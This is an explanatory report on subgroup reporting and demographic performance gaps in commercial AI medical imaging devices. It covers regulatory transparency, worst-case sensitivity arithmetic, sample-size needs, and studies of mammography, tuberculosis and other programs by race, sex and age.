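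The team also examined whether company involvement was linked to subgroup reporting. Of the 458 studies that described their funding, the product's maker had sponsored 78 (17 per cent). Sponsorship made no detectable difference to whether a study gave subgroup results (odds ratio 1.010, interval 0.492 to 1.920). In 269 studies, about half of the total, at least one author had a tie to the maker, such as a job, shares or payments. These studies were somewhat less likely to give subgroup results (odds ratio 0.736), but the interval of 0.437 to 1.23 includes no effect. Both intervals are wide, and the data are consistent with sponsorship halving the odds or nearly doubling them.

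Walston and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gaps. Researchers may leave out details that seem irrelevant to their hypothesis, patients may decline to disclose them, and leading journals prefer novel work to routine checks of products already on sale. Their review did not test these explanations. A single author ran the search and entered the data, so errors may have gone unnoticed.

### Dementia devices: summaries and articles side by side

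The review covers products sold in Europe or the United States and does not compare each article with an FDA summary. Chen and colleagues made that comparison for their 24 dementia devices. Twenty of these measure the volume of brain structures on MRI scans, according to Carey's *Data transparency is lacking for FDA-cleared Alzheimer's AI technology*. Brain structures normally shrink with age, so the age of the test patients matters a good deal for this kind of software.

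For 12 of the 24 devices, Chen and colleagues found nothing about the training or test data in either the FDA summary or a journal article. They call the test data "validation" data. The table gives the number of devices for which each source described the data and the patients, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Limited Demographic Data Transparency Found in Evidence Supporting FDA-Authorized AI Devices*.

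| Information | Training data: FDA summaries | Training data: articles | Test data: FDA summaries | Test data: articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any description of the data | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Disease status | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Age | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Sex | 4 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Articles helped most with information about the test patients, giving their age for eight devices and their sex for seven. No FDA summary gave age and only one gave sex, so the two sources together gave the sex of test patients for at most eight of the 24 devices. Articles added nothing on race or ethnicity, which one FDA summary reported.

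The team reported in its conference abstract that articles described the training data for eight devices, but its later letter in the medical journal *JAMA* gives the number as five. Although the abstract was published in December 2025, after the letter, the team would have written it before the conference that July, so five is probably the corrected figure. The difference does not affect the count of 12 devices with no information at all.

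### Japan

Japan's regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), requires each device to have a package insert, which gives clinicians essential information on safety, effectiveness and use. For *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026), Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues read the inserts for all 20 AI radiology programs that the PMDA had approved by the end of 2024. Several of these researchers also worked on the review of journal articles.

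None of the 20 inserts gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. For tests of the software on its own, none gave the patients' sex, and 16 gave no more than the number of cases. Of the other four, three named the country the cases came from, and one, for a heart-screening program used in pregnancy, stated that the patients were fetuses.

Some of these tests were too small to give useful subgroup results anyway. Fujifilm used 64 images to test a program that marks rib fractures and 36 cases to test one that looks for lung nodules.

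Makers gave Japanese hospitals more information about other parts of their tests than about the patients. Three reported separate results for different makes of scanner, and one of their programs detected 61.4 per cent of abnormalities on Konica X-rays and 67.3 per cent on Fujifilm ones. In studies of 12 products, doctors read images with and without the software, and 11 of the 12 inserts described the doctors' experience.

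Kikuchi and colleagues searched the inserts but not the PMDA's review reports, makers' white papers or journal articles, and they excluded devices that private certification bodies had assessed. They found that the document most clinicians would consult first lacks this demographic information, but someone in Japan may have published it elsewhere.

### Europe

A device needs a CE mark to be sold in the European Union. For most AI software, a private certification body checks the maker's evidence, which stays confidential. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, point out that journal articles are often the only public source of evidence.

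A review found at least one journal article for 66 per cent of the 173 CE-marked radiology products on the Health AI Register in March 2023, up from 36 per cent of 100 products in 2020. Among the 85 products in both counts, the share rose from 39 to 81 per cent. Articles tend to accumulate after a product goes on sale, so a hospital buying a new product will usually have fewer to consult.

Forty-one per cent of the newer articles used data from several hospitals, compared with 30 per cent of the older ones. Data from more than one country remained rare, at 11 per cent. Forty-five per cent of the newer articles were independent of the maker. Antonissen and colleagues did not count how many articles described the patients by age, sex or race.

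*Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), a more recent count limited to lung-nodule software, shows similar gaps. It found no peer-reviewed evidence for six of the 16 CE-marked products available in January 2025. The other ten had 60 studies in total, of which four tested the software prospectively and four used data from more than one country.

In a study published in 2024, researchers collected public documents on 14 radiology products in one of the EU's higher risk classes. The documents came from makers' websites, articles and EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. The researchers used these to score each product on 55 questions about its purpose, development, testing and limits. The scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 per cent, with a median of 29.1 per cent.

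Five of the 14 products had at least a partial comparison of results between demographic groups, and three had a description of the patients in the training data. Nearly all the useful detail came from journal articles. The ten products with an article each scored at least 22.7 per cent, while the four without one each scored no more than 11.8 per cent. The study is only a rough guide, because one person did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each maker's website.

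EUDAMED contributed little, because only four of the 14 products were in it in January 2023 and their entries had no information on how the makers had developed or tested them. Since 28 May 2026, companies have had to use four of the database's six modules, which cover companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance, according to the *EUDAMED* page of BASG, the Austrian regulator. The module for clinical investigations, the most likely place for information on test patients, is not one of the four.

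### Matching outside evidence to a US device

Foreign documents can help a US hospital only if the same product is sold in both markets. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) identified 27 AI devices for intensive care on the US market, only six of which were also available in the EU. The overlap may be larger in radiology, where the big scanner makers sell worldwide. The EU also has no public list comparable to the FDA's. Freyer and colleagues used web searches to find eight of the nine devices sold only in Europe, and found the ninth in a research paper.

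Foreign documents occasionally contain details of tests on US patients. The Japanese insert for Siemens's lung-nodule software, for example, describes a test on 232 US cases from five institutions and two public databases. It lists the four makes of scanner but not the patients' age, sex or race.

The European study found published details of the patients used to train the version of Annalise-AI's chest X-ray software sold in Europe, which the company's 2025 FDA summary leaves out. But the European version looks for 124 findings and the US version for five, so the two may not share the same training data. Journal articles have the same problem, because researchers often test an earlier version of a product or one with different settings.

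Articles and foreign documents can therefore supply the sex, and less often the age, of some patients tested with a US device. They rarely supply race, and they seldom show who was in the test set that the FDA reviewed. New tests could fill some of these gaps without the maker's help. Walston and colleagues suggest that researchers whose hospital lacks demographic records also run the product on a shared set of images with known patient details.

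## How much can one overall accuracy figure hide about a small group?

When a manufacturer publishes a single sensitivity for all patients, simple arithmetic gives the lowest sensitivity the device could have had in any one group. For a small group, this is often zero. Separate results for each group would show how the device performed on the patients tested, but results from only a few diseased patients are weak evidence of how it would perform on others.

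### The lowest sensitivity a group could have

If a test set has 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 40 of them women, and a device flags 95 of the 100, it could have found as few as 35 of the 40 women, or 87.5 per cent. That would happen if all five missed patients were women.

The same reasoning works for any group. Overall sensitivity, S, is an average of the groups' sensitivities, weighted by each group's share of the diseased patients. If a group has a share x and a sensitivity g, and everyone else has a sensitivity r, then

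S = x × g + (1 − x) × r

For a given S, g is lowest when r is as high as possible, which is 1. Setting r to 1 and solving for g gives

lowest possible g = 1 − (1 − S) / x

If the result is negative, the group's lowest possible sensitivity is zero. This happens when the group's share of the diseased patients is smaller than the share the device missed, so the device could have missed every diseased patient in the group.

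Walston and colleagues applied the formula to Lunit Insight CXR, the chest X-ray program with the most published tests in their review. The 64 sensitivity figures they collected for it from 27 studies averaged 84 per cent. Women made up 47 per cent of the patients on average, so the program's sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66 per cent (1 − 0.16/0.47 = 0.66).

They did the same for race, using the typical mix of patients in the articles that reported it:

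| Group | Share of patients | Lowest possible sensitivity if overall is 85% | If overall is 90% | If overall is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64.8% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| Asian | 14.0% | 0% | 28.7% | 64.4% |
| Black | 9.8% | 0% | 0% | 49.2% |
| Hispanic | 6.8% | 0% | 0% | 26.3% |
| Other | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A device with an overall sensitivity of 85 per cent misses 15 of every 100 diseased patients. Only 14 of those 100 are Asian, so the device could miss all 14.

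These figures are worst cases, not estimates. A device would reach them only if it found every case, or nearly every case, outside the group. Walston and colleagues say they are not questioning the published results.

Much smaller gaps are also easy to miss. Suppose a group makes up 14 per cent of patients with the disease, and a device detects 70 per cent of cases in that group and 87.4 per cent in everyone else. Its overall sensitivity is 85 per cent, only 2.4 points lower than for everyone else, although the gap between the two groups is more than 17 points.

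### Why the share of diseased patients matters

The formula requires each group's share of the patients with the disease, which studies seldom report. Walston and colleagues instead used each group's share of all patients, which is correct only if the disease is equally common in every group.

An overall accuracy figure can hide much more about a group than its share of all patients would suggest, if the group has a smaller share of confirmed cases. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people in Uganda for tuberculosis with an AI program that reads chest X-rays. Women made up 55 per cent of those screened but only 93 of the 382 confirmed cases (24 per cent). If a program had an overall sensitivity of 84 per cent in such a population, its lowest possible sensitivity for women would be 71 per cent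 when calculated from their share of all patients, but 34 per cent when calculated from their share of confirmed cases. The true split of cases between women and men may differ somewhat, because the team asked only people with raised X-ray scores for a sputum sample.

### How many patients it takes to detect a gap

The lower bound describes what could have happened among the patients in the test. Whether a gap in the test reflects a real difference depends on how many diseased patients each group contained. In the supplement to their review, Walston and colleagues give a formula for the number needed:

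n = (A + B)² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where A = z₁ × √(2p(1 − p)) and B = z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)).

| Term | Meaning | Value in the tuberculosis example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Diseased patients needed in each group | To be calculated |
| p₁ and p₂ | The two sensitivities that the study should be able to tell apart | 0.95 and 0.85 |
| p | The target sensitivity, midway between them | 0.90 |
| z₁ | Sets the risk of reporting a gap when there is none; 1.96 makes it 5 per cent | 1.96 |
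| z₂ | Sets the power, the chance of detecting a gap that is real; 0.84 makes it 80 per cent | 0.84 |

With these values, A is 0.832 and B is 0.351. The square of their sum is 1.399, and dividing that by 0.10² gives about 140 patients with the disease in each group. If one patient in ten has the disease, a study that enrols patients as they arrive needs ten times as many people, or 1,399 of each sex and 2,798 in total.

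A study of this size is designed to detect a ten-point gap, between 95 and 85 per cent. Walston and colleagues call the five points on either side of 90 per cent a "half-width", which could be misread as the gap the study can detect. By the same formula, telling 90 from 85 per cent requires about 685 diseased patients in each group, nearly five times as many.

They also mislabel the formula as the Wilson confidence interval equation, though this does not affect the arithmetic. It is the usual formula for comparing two proportions, and a dental study, *Sensitivity, Specificity, Predictive Values, and Accuracy of Three Diagnostic Tests*, uses it and describes it that way. Wilson's method gives the range of true values that fit a single measured proportion. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for each group's result and a two-proportion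 test for the gap between groups.

### The tuberculosis studies

The tuberculosis example comes from *Evaluation of C-Reactive Protein and Computer-Aided Analysis of Chest X-rays* (Bosman, Ayakaka and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested CAD4TB, a program that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, on adults with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa. Their analysis covered 1,232 people, fewer than half of the 2,798 that the formula requires.

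They had calculated that they needed 1,383 people to estimate one overall sensitivity to within five points, so the shortfall does not mean that they planned the study badly. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) gives the standard formula for such an estimate, which yields 138 diseased patients at a sensitivity of 90 per cent. The comparison between sexes needs almost the same number, 140, but in each group.

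Walston and colleagues then checked 21 tuberculosis data sets from 16 studies in the same way and found that 14 (67 per cent) may be too small to compare the sexes. The number of people tested was a poor guide to whether a set was large enough. One set of 929 people was large enough because half of them had tuberculosis. Another set of 5,887 people would have needed more than 51,000 of each sex because only 0.3 per cent had the disease.

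Only the two largest of the seven adequate data sets, with 12,890 and 23,954 people, are big enough to detect a five-point gap. That count may be too high, because it assumes that tuberculosis is equally common in both sexes. By the same method, the Ugandan study would need about 19,400 women to detect a ten-point gap. It screened 29,249 women but confirmed only 93 cases among them, well short of the 140 needed.

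A small study can still show a large gap between groups. In the study by Bosman and colleagues, CAD4TB had an overall sensitivity of 89.8 per cent, but it detected 88 of 93 cases (94.6 per cent) in one sex and 35 of 44 (79.5 per cent) in the other. If all 14 missed cases had been in the smaller group, sensitivity there would have been 68 per cent (30 of 44), the lowest possible with the same overall figure.

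Bosman and colleagues' table gives the higher figure to women, but the labels may be switched. Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues later combined most of these patients with people from a national survey in Lesotho, in *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (2025), and counted 97 women with tuberculosis. If about 93 of them came from Bosman and colleagues' study, only about four of the survey's 154 cases would have been women.

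If the program were equally sensitive in both sexes, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 1.3 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. That is below the usual 5 per cent threshold for a single comparison. But Bosman and colleagues planned to compare groups on eight characteristics, including age, smoking and HIV status, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that at least one will show a gap by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common safeguard, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With eight comparisons the threshold is 0.6 per cent, and the gap between the sexes does not meet it.

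The program's specificity was higher in the group with the lower sensitivity, at 80.4 per cent compared with 57.7 per cent. Part of the gap in sensitivity may therefore come from using one alert threshold for both sexes.

### A test with 300 patients

The tests that makers report to the FDA are usually much smaller than most of these studies, with a median of 300 patients. If 9.8 per cent of those 300 patients are Black, the test includes about 29 Black patients. If one in ten of them has the disease, the test includes about three Black patients with the disease.

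Suppose the device finds all three cases in Black patients. Its measured sensitivity for this group is 100 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 29 to 100 per cent. Wilson's method gives a narrower interval, from 44 to 100 per cent, which is still consistent with missing half of all cases. A device that finds only 60 per cent of cases in Black patients would find all three about one time in five.

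If a device finds two of the three patients in a small group who have the condition, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 9 to 99 per cent. One missed patient lowers measured sensitivity from 100 to 67 per cent, and neither figure is good evidence about the device.

Specificity is easier to measure because there are more healthy patients. The same test would include about 26 Black patients without the disease. If the device flags none of them, the exact interval runs from 87 to 100 per cent.

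To include 140 diseased Black patients at the same rates, a maker would need a test set of about 14,300 people. It would need fewer diseased Black patients if it compared them with a much larger group. If 9.8 per cent of patients are Black and 64.8 per cent are White, the formula for unequal groups gives roughly 70 to 90 diseased Black patients, which still requires a test set of 7,000 to 9,000 people.

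A table that lists patients by sex, age and race cannot show that a device works equally well for everyone. A maker could test 300 patients whose racial mix exactly matched that of the US population and still have almost no evidence on the device's sensitivity for Black patients. Conversely, as Walston and colleagues point out, a group that makes up a small share of a very large data set may contain enough patients for a reliable result.

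Research models can have the same problem. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) tested models that read heart ultrasounds, using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The confidence intervals were 21 percentage points wide for White patients and between 67 and 100 points wide for other groups, so the results for those groups were almost uninformative.

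The same difficulty arises with models that predict a patient's risk from health records. According to *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing such models, detecting a five-point gap with 80 per cent power takes roughly 8,000 patients in each group. Its simulations gave 73 per cent power at that group size, so the requirement is probably somewhat higher. The median group in its benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

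### Ways to learn more about small groups

A maker can enrich its test set by including more diseased patients from a small group than would arrive by chance. Only diseased patients count towards sensitivity, so 140 confirmed cases in Black patients are as informative about sensitivity in that group as the cases from an unenriched test set of 14,300 people. Most makers run retrospective tests, so they can search hospital archives for confirmed cases, provided the archives record race.

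Cases added to a test set to enlarge a small group have to resemble those the device will be used on in practice. Monti and colleagues warn that a sample made up only of patients referred for biopsy or surgery can distort the results. If the extra cases for one group come from a cancer centre where disease is more advanced, the device may look more accurate for that group than it is. The maker also has to reweight the groups before calculating an overall figure, because the enriched test set no longer has the usual mix of patients.

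Researchers can combine several tests of the same product. Nzimande and colleagues combined two studies of CAD4TB to make their comparisons between groups more reliable. Together, the studies included 191 men and 97 women with tuberculosis, and the number of women was still below the threshold of 140.

Pooling also mixes different kinds of patients. One of the pooled studies recruited people with symptoms at clinics, while the other was a household survey that asked for sputum mainly from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. If one study has a higher proportion of women and more cases that are hard to detect, the pooled data will show a gap between the sexes even if the program performs equally well for both within each study. Comparing the sexes within each study and then combining the differences avoids this problem.

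Researchers can pool results only if each study publishes how many patients its results are based on. Walston and colleagues found 83 studies with separate results for patient groups, and six of these did not publish patient numbers. For CAD4TB, they found ten studies, six of which had enough patients of both sexes to meet their threshold.

Makers that cannot recruit more patients can at least show how uncertain their results are. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes how makers can either make a study large enough to give precise results for each group or report each group's result with a confidence interval. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends confidence intervals for all performance estimates.

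*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* shows why intervals are useful even in a large study. It covered 45,602 women and gave intervals for all 29 of its subgroups, 25 of which had fewer than 300 cancers. Among women whose ethnicity was not specified, a group with 83 cancers, sensitivity was 6.0 points lower with AI as the second reader than with two human readers, with an interval from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher. This result proves neither harm nor equality, but a reader given only the 6.0-point difference might infer harm, and one told only that the difference was not significant might infer equality.

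To claim equal performance, a maker would have to state in advance how large a gap is acceptable and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. Few groups in current test sets are large enough for this. Makers could easily publish the raw counts, such as 35 of 44 cases found. Readers could then calculate the interval themselves, and researchers could combine the counts with those from later studies.

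## Do authorised devices work less well for some groups?

Some authorised devices work less well for some groups, at least on some measures. Researchers at Duke University found that an FDA-authorised mammography program raised more false alarms for Black women than for White women. Other teams found no clear differences with similar products, but their studies often included too few cancers in each group to rule differences out. For most authorised devices, nobody has published results by group.

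The direct evidence on this question comes from tests of commercial products. Researchers have also found large performance gaps between groups in models they built themselves. Those findings help explain how unequal performance can arise, but they do not show that a device on sale has the same problem.

### Tests with results by race

The supplement to the review by Walston and colleagues identifies the eight studies that reported both the racial mix of the patients and the product's results by race. They date from 2010 to 2024 and cover 45,586 patients, of whom 20,944 were in a single chest X-ray study. Three tested breast imaging programs, two tested chest X-ray programs, and one each tested programs for lung CT, brain CT and bone X-rays. Walston and colleagues recorded one of the eight as sponsored by the product's maker and could not determine whether two others were.

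Their review covers only radiology, so it leaves out devices for skin lesions, eye disease and heart tracings.

### A mammography program in 4,855 women

The sponsored study, *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm* (Nguyen, Ren and colleagues, 2024), came from Duke and tested a program that reads digital breast tomosynthesis, a type of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image. The researchers drew a racially diverse random sample of 1,316 White, 1,261 Black, 1,351 Asian and 927 Hispanic women who had negative screening scans from 2016 to 2019 and no diagnosis of breast cancer or atypia (abnormal cells) in the following two years.

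The program gave each scan a case score, for the certainty that the scan showed cancer, and a risk score, for the chance of cancer within a year. The team used the maker's thresholds. None of the women had cancer, so every score above a threshold was a false positive. The case score produced 816 false positives (17 per cent of women) and the risk score produced 240 (5 per cent), according to *Age, Race Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Reading by AI*, an article from the charity Breastcancer.org.

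The table gives the odds ratios for a false positive, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. A dash means the study's abstract gives no figure.

| Comparison | Case score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White women | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) | 1.5 (1.0–2.0) |
| Asian and White women | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) | – |
| Ages 41–50 and 51–60 | 0.6 (0.5–0.7) | – |
| Ages 61–70 and 51–60 | – | 3.5 (2.4–5.1) |
| Ages 71–80 and 51–60 | 1.9 (1.5–2.5) | – |
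| Extremely dense and fatty breasts | – | 2.8 (1.3–5.8) |

The odds are the number of women with a false positive divided by the number without one, so an odds ratio of 1.5 does not mean 50 per cent more false positives. If Hispanic women had the same rate as White women, the case-score figures imply false positives for roughly 16 per cent of White women, 23 per cent of Black women and 12 per cent of Asian women. A false positive would then be about 40 per cent more likely for Black women than for White women. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported a 50 per cent higher likelihood, which is the increase in the odds.

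The study cannot show whether the program misses more cancers in any group, because it included no women with cancer. If the program gives higher scores to Black women's scans in general, it may also find more of their cancers. In practice a radiologist also reads the scan, so some of the false alarms would not lead to further tests.

One researcher on the study by Nguyen and colleagues also worked at iCAD, a company that makes mammography AI. The company has little reason to want a result like this one, so its involvement is unlikely to explain the gaps. The age of the data is a bigger concern, because the scans are from 2016 to 2019 and the version of the program now on sale may behave differently.

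### Later tests of mammography programs

Later studies are much larger and mostly reassuring. The largest US one, *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026), covers 579,583 mammograms from 109 sites in four states. Radiologists read 370,692 of them before their practices adopted DeepHealth's software and 208,891 afterwards. The FDA has cleared the software, according to The ASCO Post.

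The program marks suspicious areas on a scan and puts the scan in one of four categories of suspicion. When a scan scores above a set threshold but the radiologist does not recall the woman for more tests, a breast specialist reviews it. If the specialist agrees with the program, the two doctors discuss the scan and the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman. About 8 per cent of scans had this extra review.

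Radiologists found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 scans with the new system, compared with 4.6 before. The rate rose by 20 to 23 per cent in each racial and breast-density group the study set out to examine. Louis and colleagues conclude that the benefits were equitable.

The study's counts also allow a calculation of false alarms, meaning recalls that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis.

| Group | Cancers found per 1,000 scans, before and with AI | False alarms per 1,000 scans, before and with AI | Extra false alarms per extra cancer found |
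|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.7 → 6.9 | 89.9 → 93.4 | 2.9 |
| Black | 4.5 → 5.4 | 100.1 → 105.1 | 5.5 |
| Hispanic | 3.4 → 4.1 | 104.4 → 113.6 | 12.5 |
| Other | 4.3 → 5.2 | 118.0 → 120.1 | 2.2 |

Hispanic women had about 12 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, compared with about three for White women. False alarms rose by 5.6 more per 1,000 scans for Hispanic women than for White women, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 1.1 to 10.1. That estimate does not adjust for differences between radiologists or for the number of groups compared. When Louis and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and the radiologist, they found that the new system's effect did not differ significantly between racial groups. The gap may therefore be due to chance, but it is a reason to check false alarms as well as detection.

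The intervals for the rise in detection are also wide, at 4 to 40 per cent for Black women and 1 to 47 per cent for Hispanic women, so the data do not establish that the groups benefited equally.

Louis and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity because they had too little follow-up to count the cancers that everyone missed. Suppose radiologists find 80 of every 100 cancers in one group and 60 in another, and the software raises both figures by a fifth, to 96 and 72. The relative benefit would be the same in both groups, but the gap between them would grow from 20 to 24 cancers per 100.

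The study also compares two different periods and cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the specialist review. All nine researchers work for DeepHealth, own its shares or consult for it.

Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a British study, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*. They examined 306,839 mammograms and found that screening with AI was at least as good as ordinary screening in every age, breast density and ethnic group. Many of the researchers worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which made the AI program.

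*Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025), a smaller US test of a program in everyday use, found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity by age, race or breast density. But it included only 202 patients, all of whom had gone on to a biopsy, and a sample of that size would reveal only very large gaps.

### The UK screening studies

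*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested a Google program on mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. In the UK, two people normally read each mammogram, and a panel settles the doubtful cases. The researchers replaced the second reader with the program and asked 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, to settle the 8,732 cases that needed a panel. They compared the resulting decisions with those from two human readers.

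The researchers observed no notable differences between results with and without AI in any subgroup. Overall sensitivity was 49.2 per cent with AI and 48.0 per cent without it. Both figures are low because the researchers also counted cancers that doctors found up to 39 months after the scan, many of which no reader could have seen at the time.

The study compares AI with human readers within each group, so it does not test whether screening works as well for Black women as for White women. If human readers missed more cancers in Black women than in White women, and the AI missed as many as they did in each group, the study would find no difference between the AI and the readers.

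The subgroup samples were also small. The study included 4,104 Black women, of whom about 65 had cancer if it was as common among them as in the whole sample. An estimate of sensitivity from 65 cancers has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The researchers say that studies of performance by ethnicity need test sets with extra patients from smaller groups.

A companion study by an overlapping team included the same two London services and three others. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared the program alone with the first human reader in 115,973 women. They found no systematic gaps by age, ethnicity, breast density or deprivation. In two groups, however, the program did not meet their test for sensitivity, which required it to be no more than five percentage points worse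 than the reader.

Neither failure is good evidence of harm. Among women of mixed ethnicity, there were only 21 cancers, and the program's sensitivity was 4.8 points lower than the reader's, a difference of one cancer. In the most deprived tenth of areas, the program's sensitivity was seven points higher than the reader's, and it failed only because the confidence interval was wide, from 10 points lower to 24 points higher.

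Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity in a subgroup to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms. Detecting a difference in sensitivity between two groups takes several times as many. Kelly and colleagues left out women with no later screening visit because they could not confirm that those women were free of cancer. This may have removed some of the women whom screening already serves least well.

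Xi and Golden (2026) write in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, on Google's research blog, that the company's program still needs further work to prove its effectiveness in prospective clinical practice. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about mammography devices on the US market.

### Beyond mammography

Independent tests by group are rarer in other fields. The study of Aidoc's clot detector found differences in sensitivity by race, and the study of the tuberculosis program CAD4TB found differences by sex. These differences could be due to chance.

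*Evaluating sex bias in artificial intelligence-based echocardiographic analysis* (2026) compared a heart-ultrasound program's measurements with those of clinicians. The size of the errors did not differ significantly between women and men for five of the seven measurements. The program made larger errors in men on a measure of leakage through a heart valve, and in women on a ratio that doctors use to estimate pressure in the left side of the heart. The researchers found no systematic difference by sex. The result may not apply to the many other heart-ultrasound programs sold in the United States.

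For skin and heart-tracing devices, the makers' own tests may not allow a comparison by race. Nearly all the patients in the test of DermaSensor, a skin cancer device, were White. In the test of HeartKey Rhythm, which analyses heart tracings, race was unknown for most patients. These gaps do not show that either device performs worse for any group.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* also covers eye imaging and breast ultrasound, but not all of its 27 studies test accuracy. One examined which patients had a prostate MRI scan after a raised blood test result, and another is an opinion article about preventing bias in AI. The review supports the claim that performance gaps occur, but cannot show how often they occur in authorised devices.

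### How unequal performance can arise

Research models can have much larger gaps between groups than the commercial products that researchers have tested. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examined a model trained on chest X-rays and text. It measured how often the model labelled sick patients as healthy (under-diagnosis) on 39,053 X-rays from a different country. The under-diagnosis rates for women and men differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and by 24 points for multiple nodules. The rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 differed by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48.

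Some of these gaps are based on few patients. The difference between the two age groups reached 100 points for a breathing tube in the neck, but only 163 X-rays showed one. The model is also a general-purpose research system, and a maker that trains a program for one disease and tunes its threshold may get more even results across groups.

A device can work less well for a group that supplied few of its training images. Training adjusts a program to reduce its total error over all the images. If a group supplies one image in a hundred, mistakes on that group add little to the total, so training does little to correct them. The program then applies to the group what it learned from everyone else, and it will make more mistakes if the disease or the surrounding tissue looks different in that group.

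Lunit trained its chest X-ray program on 262,445 images, all from adults, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*. The training data therefore included no examples of a healthy child's chest.

A shortage of training examples does not always cause a gap in performance, though. Only 0.9 per cent of the studies used to train Google's program came from Siemens machines. At the two London centres, screening with AI found two fewer of the 35 cancers on Siemens images than human readers did. But one of the five services in the companion study used only Siemens machines for its 23,400 women, and Kelly and colleagues report that performance was essentially consistent across manufacturers.

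If the alert threshold is fixed, anything that raises a program's scores for one group, such as denser tissue or a different scanner, will produce more alerts for that group. Some of the extra alerts will be correct and some will be false.

Kelly and colleagues found that Google's program recalled 10.9 per cent of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3 per cent of those scanned on an older one, a difference that had nothing to do with the patients' demographics. If hospitals that serve mostly one racial group bought the newer machine first, the program would appear to work differently for that group.

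Harmless features of the body can also cause false alarms. The Radiological Society of North America's press release on the Duke study, *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024), includes the scan of a 59-year-old Black woman without cancer. The program gave it a case score of 96 because of calcium deposits in her blood vessels. These deposits become more common with age, which may help explain the extra false alarms in older women, but one scan cannot establish the cause.

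**Shortcuts.** A program can also learn to use a clue that has nothing to do with the disease. This happens in several steps:

1. In the training images, the disease is more common at one hospital, or in one group of patients.
2. Something in the image gives away the hospital or the group. For example, a model can learn to recognise the hospital from the marker that shows the left or right side of the body, according to Carey, in *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*.
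3. The program raises its score when it detects that clue. This improves its accuracy on the training images, so training reinforces the habit.
4. At another hospital, the clue no longer goes with the disease. The program now misses sick patients who lack the clue and flags healthy patients who have it.

A program can use a patient's race in the same way as the hospital marker, but AI's ability to identify demographic groups from images does not prove that a particular program uses race in its diagnosis. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the program's scores differ by race among patients who have the same disease and body size and were imaged on the same scanner. None of the tests of commercial products described above did this.

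### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

A program can do worse for a group on one measure and better on another. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* (2026) describes a research model that judges from a chest X-ray whether a patient's airways are obstructed. The table compares its results for Asian and White patients. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

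| Measure | Difference for Asian patients |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 32 points lower |
| Specificity | 14 points higher |
| Positive predictive value | 26 points lower |

The model missed more cases among Asian patients but raised fewer false alarms, so looking at only one of these measures would suggest a bias against them or in their favour. The researchers attribute this to the model flagging Asian patients less readily, as obstruction was less common among them in the data. They found the same pattern in younger adults.

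The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, depends heavily on how common the disease is, so it can differ between two groups even when a program is equally accurate in both. Suppose a program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 100 people are ill. The program flags 90 of them and 90 healthy people, so half of its alerts are correct. In the second group, 50 people are ill. The program flags 45 of them and 95 healthy people, so only 32 per cent of its alerts are correct.

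Calibration is another way to judge a score. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 2 per cent of patients with a predicted risk of 2 per cent develop the disease. A fair score should be well calibrated in every group, but even then it can produce more false positives in one group than in another.

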